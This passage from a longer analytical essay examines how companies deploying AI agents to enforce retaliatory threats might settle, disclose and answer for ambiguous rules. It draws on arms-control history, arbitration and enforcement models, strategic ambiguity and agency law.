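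| Soviet SS-19 missile | Whether it was "heavy" | The two sides later defined "heavy" by weight in the SALT II treaty |

The SS-19 dispute is the closest to Alpha's trouble with "seriously". The interim agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into ones for heavy missiles, but the two sides never agreed on a definition of "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the Americans said they would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest existing light one. The Soviets made clear that they disagreed, and later deployed the larger SS-19. The State Department accepted that this did not violate the agreement. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner until 1976, told the senators that one-sided interpretations were not binding and that the United States could not rely on them to influence the Soviets.

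The record is encouraging, because each government sometimes changed what it was doing or accepted an explanation without admitting a violation. Graybeal partly credited privacy, which let the two sides discuss an ambiguous event before outsiders concluded that somebody had cheated. But this account comes from American officials testifying while the Senate was considering SALT II, so they had a reason to present the commission as a success.

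The process was also slow and depended on political goodwill. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the first Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission, and that public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder. In 1997 the commission drew a line between restricted ABM systems and permitted defences against shorter-range missiles. Cerniello reports in *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords* that this took nearly four years. Alpha's agent may have to decide within minutes, so a commission could help it only by settling cases in advance.

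### The 1985 reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty. The treaty banned developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems. It defined an ABM system as one for countering strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On the traditional reading, "currently" meant that the list described the technology of 1972, so the ban also covered later inventions such as a laser in orbit. The administration argued that the ban covered only the listed technologies. The administration read a separate statement on systems based on "other physical principles" as restricting their deployment but not their testing.

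A test of a space-based laser therefore distinguished the two readings, which mattered because President Reagan wanted a national missile defence. The administration said its programme would follow the traditional reading for the time being. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the records and rejected the new reading in 1987. Congress then restricted funding for tests that depended on it, and the Clinton administration returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

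The commission already existed in 1985, but the Americans still chose their reading without Soviet agreement. A forum for joint interpretation doesn't stop a party from reinterpreting the text alone when it has a strong reason to. Much of the effective resistance came from inside the United States, where Congress controlled the funding, and a company may have no internal body with similar power.

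Alpha and Beta could protect themselves better by recording how the rule applies to specific cases, as well as its text. The answer "Testing a laser in orbit is forbidden" would have been harder to reinterpret than a definition containing the word "currently". They could also configure both agents to accept a new reading only when both companies have signed it, but Alpha then couldn't correct a mistake in the contract's rule without Beta's signature.

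### Exchanging test cases

Alpha and Beta don't need to debate the whole clause. They can find out where they disagree as follows:

1. Each company writes a list of hypothetical events. A solver adds events that separate the readings they have drafted.
2. Each company answers every case privately, and they exchange answers at the same moment, so that neither can adjust its answers after seeing the other's.
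3. They record the cases on which they agree, and both agents must give those answers in tests.
4. They negotiate over the remaining cases and then write a rule that fits all the answers.

If Alpha answers according to R1 and Beta according to R2, the comparison might look like this:

| Outage | Who caused it | Confidence | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Staff | 95% | Hold back | Hold back |
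| 90 minutes | Staff | 95% | Retaliate | Retaliate |
| 40 minutes | Staff | 95% | Retaliate | Hold back |
| 90 minutes | Contractor | 95% | Retaliate | Hold back |
| 90 minutes | Staff | 80% | Retaliate | Hold back |

The last three cases separate the disputes over length, contractors and confidence, so each company can give way on one in return for getting its way on another. Suppose each company divides ten points among the three disputes according to how much it cares about each. Alpha gives six points to contractors, because Beta could otherwise attack through them, and two to each of the others. Beta gives five points to confidence, because it fears being punished for somebody else's attack, three to length and two to contractors. If they split every dispute evenly, each gets about five points. If Alpha gets its way on contractors and Beta on the other two, Alpha gets six points and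 Beta gets eight.

The resulting rule requires a 60-minute outage and 90% confidence, and it covers attacks by contractors. Beta is not punished for the contractor's 40-minute outage, but it can no longer escape punishment for a long, well-documented attack by hiring someone else to carry it out.

### Retaliating only if both readings require it

The agents need a rule to follow while the companies are still negotiating. One option is to retaliate only if both readings require it. Under that rule, Alpha's agent would not retaliate after the contractor's outage, so the feud would never start.

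Beta wins every disputed case under this apparent compromise. Because R2 is narrower than R1, the both-readings rule always gives the same answer as R2. The opposite rule, retaliating if either reading requires it, always gives the same answer as R1.

The both-readings rule also rewards Beta for claiming ever narrower readings, because the agent never punishes acts outside the reading Beta claims and so doesn't deter them. If Beta says that a serious outage lasts at least 90 minutes, it can cause an 89-minute outage without retaliation. It could then claim that the clause covers only staff who act on written orders from Beta's board.

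Sometimes the rule is narrower than either side wants. Suppose Alpha's reading requires an outage of 60 minutes but includes outages caused by contractors, while Beta's requires 30 minutes but includes only those caused by staff. If Beta's staff cause a 40-minute outage, the agent does not retaliate, even though Beta's own reading covers the event.

The companies can limit the damage by submitting their readings before any incident and setting an expiry date for the rule. Beta then can't invent a narrower reading to excuse something it has already done. It can still exaggerate in its first submission, so the companies need a way to make exaggeration risky.

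### An arbiter who must pick one proposal whole

An arbiter who splits the difference gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. If Alpha proposes 30 minutes and Beta proposes 60, the result is 45, but Beta can raise it to 75 by proposing 120. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one proposal and the arbiter must choose one of them unchanged, so an absurd proposal will probably lose. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s.

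Henry Farber modelled the method in 1980, and Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill analysed it in 1983. Suppose the arbiter has a threshold in mind and picks whichever proposal is closer. Alpha proposes *a* minutes and Beta proposes a larger number, *b*. Let *F* be the probability that the arbiter's threshold is below their midpoint, in which case Alpha wins. The expected result is *aF* + *b*(1 − *F*). A more extreme proposal gives a company a better result if it wins, but makes it less likely to win. These effects balance when *b* − *a* = 1/*f*, where *f* is the probability density of the arbiter's threshold at its median. If the companies' uncertainty about the threshold follows a bell curve, the gap between their proposals is about 2.5 standard deviations.

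Suppose both companies expect the arbiter to favour about 45 minutes. With a standard deviation of 4 minutes, they will propose 40 and 50. With a standard deviation of 12, they will propose 30 and 60, which is where R1 and R2 already were. The method therefore brings the proposals together only if the companies can predict the arbiter's decision fairly closely, and earlier rulings on hypothetical outages would help them do so. The model assumes that neither company minds risk, and one that does will propose something more moderate.

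However, final-offer arbitration may not reduce the number of disputes that reach the arbiter. In laboratory bargaining experiments that Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues published in 1992, disputes were at least as common under this method as under ordinary arbitration.

Choosing whole proposals can also produce bad combinations. An arbiter who wants to count contractors and require 90% confidence can't have both, because R1 has the first and R2 has the second. Either company could also hide one extreme term in an otherwise reasonable proposal. The arbiter would do better to choose separately on length, contractors and confidence, using the three cases that isolate them.

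The arbiter could be an AI system. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä imagines rival AI systems jointly building a much more capable arbitrator, so that no single builder could secretly bias it. It would verify whether the systems' commitments were sincere, but running it might take more resources than the resulting deals were worth. A human panel could do the much smaller job of choosing between two written thresholds.

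An arbiter suits a contract better than a one-sided threat. If Alpha makes the threat alone, the arbiter has no authority unless Alpha grants it, and a threshold that seems fair to an outsider may not be the one Alpha meant.

### Bargaining for loopholes

A hostile Beta would use these talks to look for loopholes. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that exact numerical limits on testing "in an ABM mode" could have invited the other side to design around them, and that general language often leaves more room to challenge what the other side does. He also warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to learn what American intelligence could detect. Similarly, if Alpha keeps asking about nine-minute outages, Beta may guess that Alpha's agent checks the network only every ten minutes.

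General language worked for the commission because people discussed each case afterwards, but Alpha's agent needs a cutoff, whether or not Beta helps to choose it. The companies' contract could combine an exact condition for retaliation, which the agents would follow, with a general ban on harming each other's networks, which would let people deal with everything else. If Beta caused a series of outages just below the threshold, Alpha's agent would not retaliate, but Alpha's managers could still complain or end the contract.

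Alpha also learns from the bargaining. If Beta concedes everything else to exempt contractors, Alpha should monitor them. Alpha can refuse a bad bargain and still make whatever one-sided threats it is free to make.

### When the sides disagree about what is fair

Test cases can't settle every disagreement, because Alpha and Beta may agree about what each reading would do and still disagree about which is fairer. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and illustrate it with a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays them 4 and 1, which is the larger total, and the other pays them 2 each, which is more equal. If they toss a coin, they expect 3 and 1.5, which maximizes the product of their payoffs. Each solution follows from a respectable principle, so a player can hold out for its favourite without being dishonest.

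The paper's remedy is to give an agent several acceptable standards instead of one. If the other player seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again from its own set, and it punishes only if it detects real defection. This significantly improved cooperation. In the repeated version of the payoff game, the players failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. However, the agents knew each other's rewards exactly, which Alpha and Beta would not.

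However, a flexible agent can be exploited. If one agent accepts either standard and the other accepts only its favourite, they end up with the inflexible agent's favourite. The both-readings rule has the same weakness, because Alpha adjusts to whatever Beta claims. Alpha could make its concessions conditional, for example by accepting 60 minutes only if Beta agrees to count contractors. That makes Alpha harder to exploit, but it also makes a deal less likely if Beta won't compromise. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental.

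The companies may find it easier to agree on a procedure, such as a coin toss or an arbiter, than on a standard of fairness. They have the best chance of agreeing before the first outage. If their contract applies in both directions, neither company knows at that point whose contractors will cause it.

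## Should the counterparty be told which reading was chosen?

If Alpha makes its threat alone, or if its talks with Beta fail, its agent will still follow some reading. Alpha then has to decide whether to tell Beta which one.

The best reason to tell Beta is to prevent accidents. If Beta knows that its contractors count, it can supervise them more closely and warn Alpha before the contractors do risky maintenance.

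Telling Beta also limits the damage from a wrong reading. If Alpha meant R2 and the agent follows R1 by mistake, Beta will probably just be more careful than Alpha wanted. Beta may also ask why such short outages count, and Alpha could then discover the mistake before the agent acts on it.

But Beta also learns that it can cause a 29-minute outage without retaliation. If other people see the rule, they learn what would make Alpha's agent cut Beta off, and a competitor of Beta's might find that useful.

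### Lazear's speeding model

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether police should announce which roads they are watching. The model has *Z* miles of road and *G* police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains *V* from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of *K* if an officer is watching it.

If the police choose their positions at random and keep them secret, the chance of a fine on any given mile is *G*/*Z*, so the expected fine is *KG*/*Z*. Every mile looks the same to the driver, who therefore speeds everywhere if *KG*/*Z* is less than *V* and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their positions, the driver obeys the limit on those *G* miles, as long as *K* is more than *V*, and speeds on all the others. Announcing is therefore better when

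*KG*/*Z* < *V* < *K*

The left half of this condition means that secret enforcement is too weak to deter anyone, and the right half means that a fine is large enough to deter if it is certain to be imposed.

Now suppose Beta has ten kinds of provocation available. Each is worth 20 to Beta, and retaliation costs it 50.

| Kinds the rule covers | Beta's expected loss per provocation if it doesn't know which | Kinds deterred by secrecy | Kinds deterred by disclosure |
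|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 40 | 10 | 8 |

If the rule covers three of the ten kinds and Beta doesn't know which, Beta expects to lose 15 each time, less than it gains, so it commits all ten. Disclosure deters three of them. If the rule covers five, Beta expects to lose 25, so secrecy deters all ten while disclosure deters only five. The better choice for deterrence changes at four kinds, where Beta's expected loss equals its gain.

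When the rule covers three kinds, Alpha can do better than with full secrecy or full disclosure. It can publish a list of seven kinds and truthfully announce that exactly three kinds trigger retaliation, all of them on the list. Beta's expected loss on each listed kind is then 50 × 3/7, or about 21, so it avoids all seven. With an eighth kind on the list, the expected loss falls to about 19, and Beta ignores the whole list.

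Lazear discusses mixtures like this one. On the July 4 weekend of 2004, for example, the California Highway Patrol announced that it was concentrating its search for drunk drivers on 250 miles of Interstate 80. In *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, Hernández and Neeman (2022) study the more general problem of how to divide enforcement between places and what to tell people about it.

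An enforcer may also keep its rules secret for its own gain. Lazear points out that a tax authority may prefer secrecy even when secrecy deters nobody, because it collects more in fines than it would from honest taxpayers. Alpha normally gains nothing by cutting Beta off, but it might if it wants an excuse to end the relationship. Beta therefore has reason to be suspicious of a partner that threatens it and won't explain what the threat covers.

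### Where Alpha differs from the police

Secrecy works in this model only if Beta knows roughly how many kinds the rule covers. If the rule covers five but Beta thinks it covers two, Beta expects to lose 10 each time and commits all ten. Alpha could announce the number without listing the kinds, but that would help only if Beta believed it.

Beta must also be unable to learn by trying. Police can move every day, but Alpha's rule stays the same. Suppose the rule covers five kinds of provocation and Beta tries one. It gains 20 and has a 50% chance of losing 50, so it loses 5 on average. But half the time nothing happens, and Beta then knows a safe provocation that it can repeat for another 20. One repeat is enough to make the trial worthwhile. Drivers in India similarly learned where fixed police checkpoints were and avoided them.

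Alpha could prevent this by having the agent choose five new kinds every month. But the agent would then ignore some attacks that Alpha wants to punish and punish some acts that Alpha doesn't mind, so there would have been little point in working out what Alpha meant.

Lazear also assumes that speeding on one mile is no substitute for speeding on another. But if Beta wants only one way to hurt Alpha, telling it that three of the ten kinds are dangerous won't deter it, because it will use one of the other seven. Telling it that seven are dangerous doesn't help either, since it then knows that the other three are safe. This is probably the best argument for secrecy against a determined enemy, though secrecy still requires a rule broad enough for Beta to fear.

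The model has no accidents, and its police lose nothing by punishing people. Alpha, however, loses business whenever it cuts Beta off, and a false retaliation also punishes a partner Alpha did not want to punish. If three kinds are covered and Alpha keeps them secret, Beta commits all ten and Alpha's agent retaliates three times. If Alpha discloses them, a Beta that calculates correctly never triggers retaliation. Counting Alpha's own losses therefore strengthens the case for disclosure.

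The most important difference is why the rule leaves things out. Police leave roads unwatched because there are too few officers, but software can cover all ten kinds of provocation at almost no extra cost. If Alpha's rule covers only three, Alpha probably thinks the other seven don't deserve a month without a connection. Telling Beta this does limited harm, since Alpha can still complain about the other seven or end the contract.

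Other gaps exist because the agent can't detect an act or prove who did it. For example, nine-minute outages that fall between checks ten minutes apart go undetected. Alpha has good reason to keep these gaps secret while it fixes them.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper applies a checklist to a proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The checklist requires that a rival can understand the red line and cannot take the unwanted action without crossing it. If a rule met only the first requirement, Beta would learn from it exactly how to do the harm without triggering retaliation.

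### Evidence on clear and unclear lines

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected data on every land grab since 1918 in which a state took territory and left its rival to decide whether to fight over it. Two thirds of them targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a place where the border was unclear. States chose such places because they could gain something there with less risk of starting a war. The two-thirds figure doesn't measure how much an unclear border raises the risk of a land grab, since that also depends on how much territory was grey. But because most territory isn't grey, the figure is still evidence that grey areas attract land grabs.

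This is a reason not to leave Beta guessing what "attack" covers. A hostile Beta could exploit the doubt, as the land-grabbing states did, and argue afterwards that it never crossed a line. This is also a reason to doubt that a published line is uniquely easy to exploit.

Altman, who studies what challengers can get away with, later used declassified documents to examine eleven red lines in the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that leaders often do best by combining clear demands with vagueness about the consequences of ignoring them. Data on economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000 give this some support. Governments specified their demands in 74% of threats, and those threats succeeded more often. They specified the consequences in only 47%. Governments may have been most specific when they already expected to win, so the sanctions data are suggestive at best.

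A laboratory experiment at Purdue University tested whether enforcers do better by revealing or hiding what they watch. In the experiment, 182 students played a game modelled on police and drivers, although the instructions used neutral labels. The "officer" divided monitoring between two roads, and the "driver" could speed on either road or not at all. Drivers always learned the total amount of monitoring, but they learned how it was divided only if the officer revealed it.

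Hiding the division made drivers more cautious when there was little monitoring and more willing to take risks when there was a lot. An officer who wanted to prevent speeding therefore had to pay for more monitoring when the division was hidden than when it was disclosed, and earned less. Given the choice, officers whose job was prevention revealed the division in 74% of rounds, while officers who earned money by catching speeders revealed it in 64% to 67%.

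The result casts some doubt on Lazear's argument that heavy but secret enforcement would stop everyone, because some people respond to that uncertainty by taking a chance. But the students were playing for about $25 each, and a company that could lose its payment connection might be more careful. The students also knew what counted as speeding, so the experiment tested uncertainty about monitoring, not about what a rule means. Nobody knows whether an AI agent working for Beta would take the same chance.

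Field evidence on drunk driving also favours publicity. In Tennessee, police ran almost 900 checkpoints and advertised them heavily on television and radio and in newspapers. Researchers credited the programme with a reduction of over 20% in fatal drunk-driving crashes, compared with places that had no checkpoints. They couldn't separate the effect of the advertising from that of the checkpoints themselves.

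### Unclear triggers and unclear will

Several models show that ambiguity can deter, but most concern a different kind of ambiguity from Alpha's. The usual example is US policy on Taiwan, which RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes as keeping China and Taiwan guessing about whether, and how far, the United States would intervene in a war. Both know that the event that matters most is a Chinese attack, but they don't know how the United States would respond to one.

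The policy is meant to solve moral hazard, where people take more risks because they are protected from the consequences. If the United States promised to defend Taiwan whatever happened, Taiwan might spend less on its own defence or provoke China, but China might attack if the United States promised to stay out.

*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a game-theoretic paper, finds that the best deterrent is ambiguity so strong that nobody can put a probability on American intervention. In its model, China acts as if the United States would fight, and Taiwan acts as if the United States wouldn't. If both think the chance is between 20% and 80%, and each plans for the outcome it fears, China plans for 80% and Taiwan for 20%. The strategy depends on that caution, and the drivers at Purdue were not always cautious. The strategy is also available only to a great power sufficiently stronger than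 its rival, since an equally strong rival could offer Taiwan its own guarantee.

Benson, in *Constructing International Security*, counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats against a member. In 74 of them the allies promised help unconditionally, in 139 they promised it only if an outsider started the conflict, and in 46 they left themselves free to decide whether to help. Benson treats the last kind of promise as a probability of intervening, and suggests that a state could in principle tie its decision to a random event that nobody controls.

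An AI agent could do this more easily than a government. Alpha could publish R1 in full and have the agent retaliate after 60% of covered provocations, using a public source of random numbers. With the figures above, Beta would expect to lose 30 for a gain of 20, so the threat would still deter it. If deterrence failed, Alpha would cut Beta off less often than if it always retaliated. Alpha would make its response uncertain without hiding what counts as an attack. Models in which the will to retaliate is unclear therefore give Alpha no reason to keep its reading secret.

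One of Benson's cases involves an unclear trigger. In 1954 Mao Zedong's forces were shelling Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists on Taiwan. The United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores, and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". The treaty left open whether an attack on Quemoy would trigger the US commitment. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, called the strategy "deterrence by uncertainty". The Americans also exchanged secret notes with Chiang stating that the United States would decide for itself whether to help him.

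Even this treaty was clear about the territory the Americans cared about most. The uncertainty covered places where they had not yet decided what to do and where Chiang might have dragged them into a war. Alpha's agent can't wait for a decision unless somebody programs it to. Once it follows R1, the question about contractors is settled, and only Beta is uncertain of the answer.

A party's capabilities can also be ambiguous. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small country that may or may not have advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. Doubt about its weapons protects it even if it has none, so it has less reason to acquire them. But because of this doubt, a big power sometimes mistakenly attacks a country that turns out to be armed. Saddam Hussein refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's advanced weapons even after it had none, because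 he thought removing it would encourage his enemies to attack.

Alpha's monitoring is its closest equivalent to hidden weapons. Not knowing when the agent checks may deter Beta from causing short outages that the agent would never see. Alpha can keep the monitoring schedule secret while publishing what counts as an attack.

### Third parties who want Beta punished

Suppose Gamma competes with Beta and would profit if Alpha cut Beta off for a month. If Alpha publishes R1, Gamma learns that to trigger the cutoff it needs a 30-minute outage, a Beta contractor, and enough evidence to make the agent 70% confident. It could bribe the contractor or steal a password and leave a trail leading to Beta.

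Publishing a standard of proof can make the evidence less reliable. Suppose that Beta caused 90 of the last 100 outages in which somebody used a Beta password. A password supports 90% confidence in Beta's guilt, just enough to meet R2's standard. If publishing the standard adds 20 forgeries for every 100 such outages, Beta is responsible for only 90 out of 120, or 75%. An agent that still treats a password as 90% proof will retaliate against Beta for Gamma's forgeries. Alpha would need to recalculate its confidence after publishing, but the new figure would depend on how many people want to frame Beta, which is hard to know.

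Research on alliances covers a related problem, in which the troublemaker is on the defender's own side. Benson argues that a firm American promise to defend the small islands might have let Chiang provoke the Chinese Communists and entrap the United States. The islands were already staging points for skirmishes, and it was hard to tell who had started each one. Similarly, if Alpha promises to punish any serious outage, an Alpha subsidiary in a dispute with Beta might provoke an outage. Gamma differs from Chiang because it doesn't need Alpha's protection and may be unknown to both companies.

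Keeping the chosen reading secret gives limited protection against Gamma, because Gamma can guess that a three-hour outage with logs that name Beta will trigger almost any reading. It is harder for Gamma to guess which evidence the agent checks and how much weight it gives each item, so Alpha can publish which acts count and withhold those details. Alpha can also require evidence that outsiders find hard to fake, such as records signed with a key that only Beta's security team holds.

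### Publishing part of the reading

Alpha can publish the trigger but not the response. This is close to what Altman's study of the Cuban crisis recommends, and it gives a careful Beta everything it needs to avoid accidents. Alpha might announce that outages of 30 minutes count and that it will suspend the connection, without saying for how long. But the threat still has to be somewhat specific. A completely vague one, such as GPT-5.2's warning of "appropriate measures" in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, commits the side making it to very little.

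Alternatively, Alpha can publish only the clear cases. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* describes a Harvard student debate that raised a similar compromise, with a hard red line against invasion and ambiguity about blockades and lesser pressure. The debate offers arguments rather than findings. Participants worried that spelling out a red line might invite China to test everything short of it, and that a blockade or cyberattack might kill many people without meeting the published definition.

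Suppose Alpha adopts the compromise and publishes that outages under 20 minutes are safe and that outages of 60 minutes or more trigger retaliation. Beta thinks the real threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in between. If Beta gains 20 from an outage of any length and still loses 50 when Alpha retaliates, it will risk any outage shorter than 36 minutes, because the chance of retaliation is then below 40%.

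- If the real threshold is 60 minutes, the vague range deters outages of 36 to 60 minutes that the agent would not have punished.
- If the real threshold is 30 minutes, Beta causes outages of 30 to 36 minutes and the agent retaliates. Beta would have avoided them if it had known the rule.

Leaving a range vague therefore suits a lenient rule better than a strict one. But if Beta works this out, it may take the vagueness as a sign that the rule is lenient, which would shrink the advantage.

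Published examples can also mislead even when they are true. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a cautious player, who picks the option with the better worst case, and an opponent, who can truthfully reveal some of its future moves. In one game, the cautious player can go left and get 0 or 2, or go right and get 1 or 3. Without any disclosure, it goes right, because 1 is better than 0, and ends up with 3. If the opponent reveals that it would choose the outcome worth 2 on the left, the cautious player goes left, because a guaranteed 2 is better than a worst case of 1. The cautious player then gets 1 less than it would have without the disclosure, and the opponent gets 1 more.

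Artemov and Prud'homme prove that a few such disclosures can steer a long game. If each player has *n* two-way decisions, the opponent needs at most *n* revelations to bring about any outcome that this kind of disclosure can achieve. Their result assumes a player who always looks at the worst case, which Beta may not do. But Alpha could still steer Beta by publishing ten true examples that all involve Beta's staff. Beta might conclude that contractors don't count and stop watching them. So if Alpha publishes only some cases, it needs to state which questions they leave open.

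### A stricter rule for the public

In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) distinguishes between conduct rules, which lawmakers use to tell the public how to behave, and decision rules, which they use to tell officials how to treat people. The two are usually the same, but Dan-Cohen asks readers to imagine the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, so that lawmakers could send each group a different message.

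Dan-Cohen's example is duress, when somebody commits a crime because of a threat that even a judge might have given in to. Punishing that person seems unfair, but a law that excuses duress may weaken people's resolve to resist. In the imaginary world, the law can both deter and show mercy, because the public hears only that the crime is forbidden, while judges hear that they shouldn't punish people who acted under duress.

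Alpha could publish R1 while its agent follows R2. Beta would then try to prevent 30-minute outages and would supervise its contractors. If a contractor caused a 40-minute outage anyway, the agent would not retaliate. Beta would have little reason to complain, since people seldom object to escaping a punishment they expected. Dan-Cohen makes the same point about criminal law.

In software, it is easy to publish one rule and have the agent follow another, because the published text and the agent's code are separate files. Keeping the agent's rule secret is harder. Dan-Cohen admits in a footnote that the public might guess the decision rule from the pattern of outcomes. After a few contractors cause 40-minute outages and Alpha does not retaliate, Beta will suspect that R1 is not the real rule, and it may start to doubt Alpha's other threats as well.

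If Alpha announces that it will cut Beta off after every 30-minute outage, knowing that its agent won't, the announcement is a lie. Dan-Cohen identifies this kind of separation between the announced rule and the rule applied in real legal systems, but doesn't endorse it. Alpha can get much of the benefit truthfully by announcing that it forbids everything covered by R1 and may respond to any of it, provided its managers actually consider the cases the agent passes over. It can also show the agent's rule to an outside auditor, who can check that the announcement is true.

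Alpha should never do the reverse and publish R2 while the agent follows R1. Beta would lose its connection over acts it had good reason to think were safe, and the hidden part of R1 would have deterred nothing.

### Disclosure between agents

If Alpha keeps any part of its reading secret, Beta may suspect that Alpha made the reading up after the event. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) presents a way to commit to hidden rules. The person who sets the rules first publishes a commitment message and keeps some data private. Later, that person publishes an outcome with a second message, and if the outcome doesn't follow from the original rules, the other players find out. Alpha could publish such a commitment to its reading before deployment. This would stop Alpha from lowering the threshold after an outage, but it wouldn't help Beta avoid causing one.

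Beta's agent might be able to inspect the rule without keeping a copy. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes running AI agents inside secure hardware that can guarantee the deletion of what they have learned. In one use, a seller shows an invention to a buyer's agent, which forgets it if there is no deal. Beta's agent could similarly compare a maintenance plan with Alpha's rule and keep only the answer, "safe" or "not safe". A few well-chosen questions can still reveal the threshold, so Alpha would have to limit the number of questions or accept only real plans.

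DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, go further and let each agent decide what to reveal after reading the other's program. Their example is two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first country offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

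The first country won't attack without knowing where the weak point is, because its chance of guessing right is one half and a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help. An inspection would show it where to attack, so a strong opponent keeps inspectors out. If the first country thinks its opponent is unlikely to be strong, it offers too little and they go to war, even though both would have preferred a deal based on the opponent's actual strength.

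Conditional disclosure removes this obstacle. Each side submits a program that reads the other's program before revealing anything. If the other program will also disclose its information and carry out the agreed split, both sides reveal what they know. Otherwise, the program keeps its information private and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can reach any efficient outcome, provided it gives each side at least what it could secure while being punished. They also show how to write programs that come close to this without requiring identical code from both sides.

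In Alpha's case, Beta needs to know what counts as an attack so that it doesn't trigger retaliation by accident, but it could exploit the ten-minute gap between checks if it knew about it. If a Beta agent's program guarantees that it won't exploit the gap, Alpha's agent could reveal the whole rule to it without helping an enemy plan an attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe an ideal and acknowledge that current systems lack the transparency and power to commit that it requires. Reading the code of Beta's agent is also not enough if Beta can replace the agent the next day. A promise in the agent's code doesn't bind Beta's staff either, so the agent would have to hide the rule from them too. Until Alpha can verify all this, it is safer to separate the two kinds of information by hand, publishing what counts as an attack and leaving the monitoring schedule out of the document.

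## Who answers for a wrong reading, and what record shows how it was chosen?

Suppose a Beta contractor causes a 40-minute outage. Alpha's agent, 80% confident of the cause, follows R1 and cuts Beta off for 30 days. Beta loses $3 million in business. Alpha's chief executive then says that Alpha meant R2 and never wanted to punish Beta for this.

Beta wants its connection back and its $3 million. Alpha wants to know whether it can recover the money from whoever chose the wrong reading. Both want an explanation, and different people may be responsible for each of these. For example, an engineer may be the only person who can explain why the rule requires 30 minutes, without owing Beta any compensation.

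Beta's claim depends less on what Alpha meant than on what Alpha promised Beta. If Alpha's contract promises to keep the connection open except after an attack by Beta, a court will ask what the contract means by "Beta", not what Alpha had in mind when it instructed its agent. The contract may therefore permit a false retaliation, or forbid one that Alpha intended. If Alpha never promised Beta a connection, Beta may have no legal claim, however badly the agent read Alpha's sentence. The discussion from here on assumes that Alpha did promise one, and that the promise has no exception for a contractor's outage unless the two companies agreed on one.

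### Who owes what under each arrangement

| Who chose R1 | Who answers to Beta | Who answers to Alpha | Who can explain the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Alpha | Its supplier, if it broke a promise or was careless | Perhaps nobody |
| The translator | Alpha | The translator, if it should have asked | The translator |
| Alpha | Alpha | The manager who chose, inside the company | The manager |
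| Alpha and Beta together | Nobody, if the agent had its facts right | Alpha's negotiators | Both companies |

A company generally can't escape a claim by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that recent proposals for domestic law would likewise treat AI agents as legal agents whose acts count as their principals' acts. Holding the principal responsible seems right for threats, because Alpha decided to make the threat, benefits if it works, and can switch the agent off.

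Joint agreement is the exception. If Beta signed a contract that adopts R1, the agent did what Beta accepted, and Alpha can't get out of the contract by saying that it privately meant R2. Beta can still complain if the agent had its facts wrong, for example because a competitor forged the logs. A shop that takes payments through Beta can also complain, at least commercially, because it never agreed to R1.

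An old English case is a useful guide to whether Alpha or a translator should answer for a wrong reading. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a buyer ordered 500 tons of sugar through agents in Mauritius, who could get only about 400 tons and shipped that, and the buyer refused it. The House of Lords found the order ambiguous and held that a principal who gives an ambiguous order can't disown an agent who honestly and reasonably adopts one of its meanings. The English Court of Appeal qualified this in 1983, saying that an agent who can see the ambiguity may have to ask about it first, if there is time.

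That qualification counts against Alpha's translator more than it would have against the sugar buyers, who dealt with their principal by sea mail. The translator had weeks before deployment and could have sent Alpha a message in a minute. "Seriously" is obviously ambiguous, so a translator who typed 30 without asking has a poor defence. The translator has a much better defence if the ambiguity appeared only later, when Beta split into two companies.

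An AI agent has no money and no legal duty to Alpha, so Alpha can only turn to the agent's supplier. If Alpha wrote "use your own judgment", it accepted the risk that it would dislike the agent's judgment. The supplier would be at fault only for something worse, such as falsely advertising that the agent asks before acting on an ambiguous instruction.

### When the principal is a state

Now let Alpha and Beta be countries, with a treaty that obliges Alpha to keep the payment link open. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the general rules that the International Law Commission adopted for such cases. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. Five other articles help to settle whose conduct counts:

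| Article | What counts as the state's conduct | How it could apply to Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of state organs, at any level | Alpha's law makes the agent part of its central bank |
| 5 | Acts of others whom the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when acting in that capacity | A private firm runs the agent under a legal mandate |
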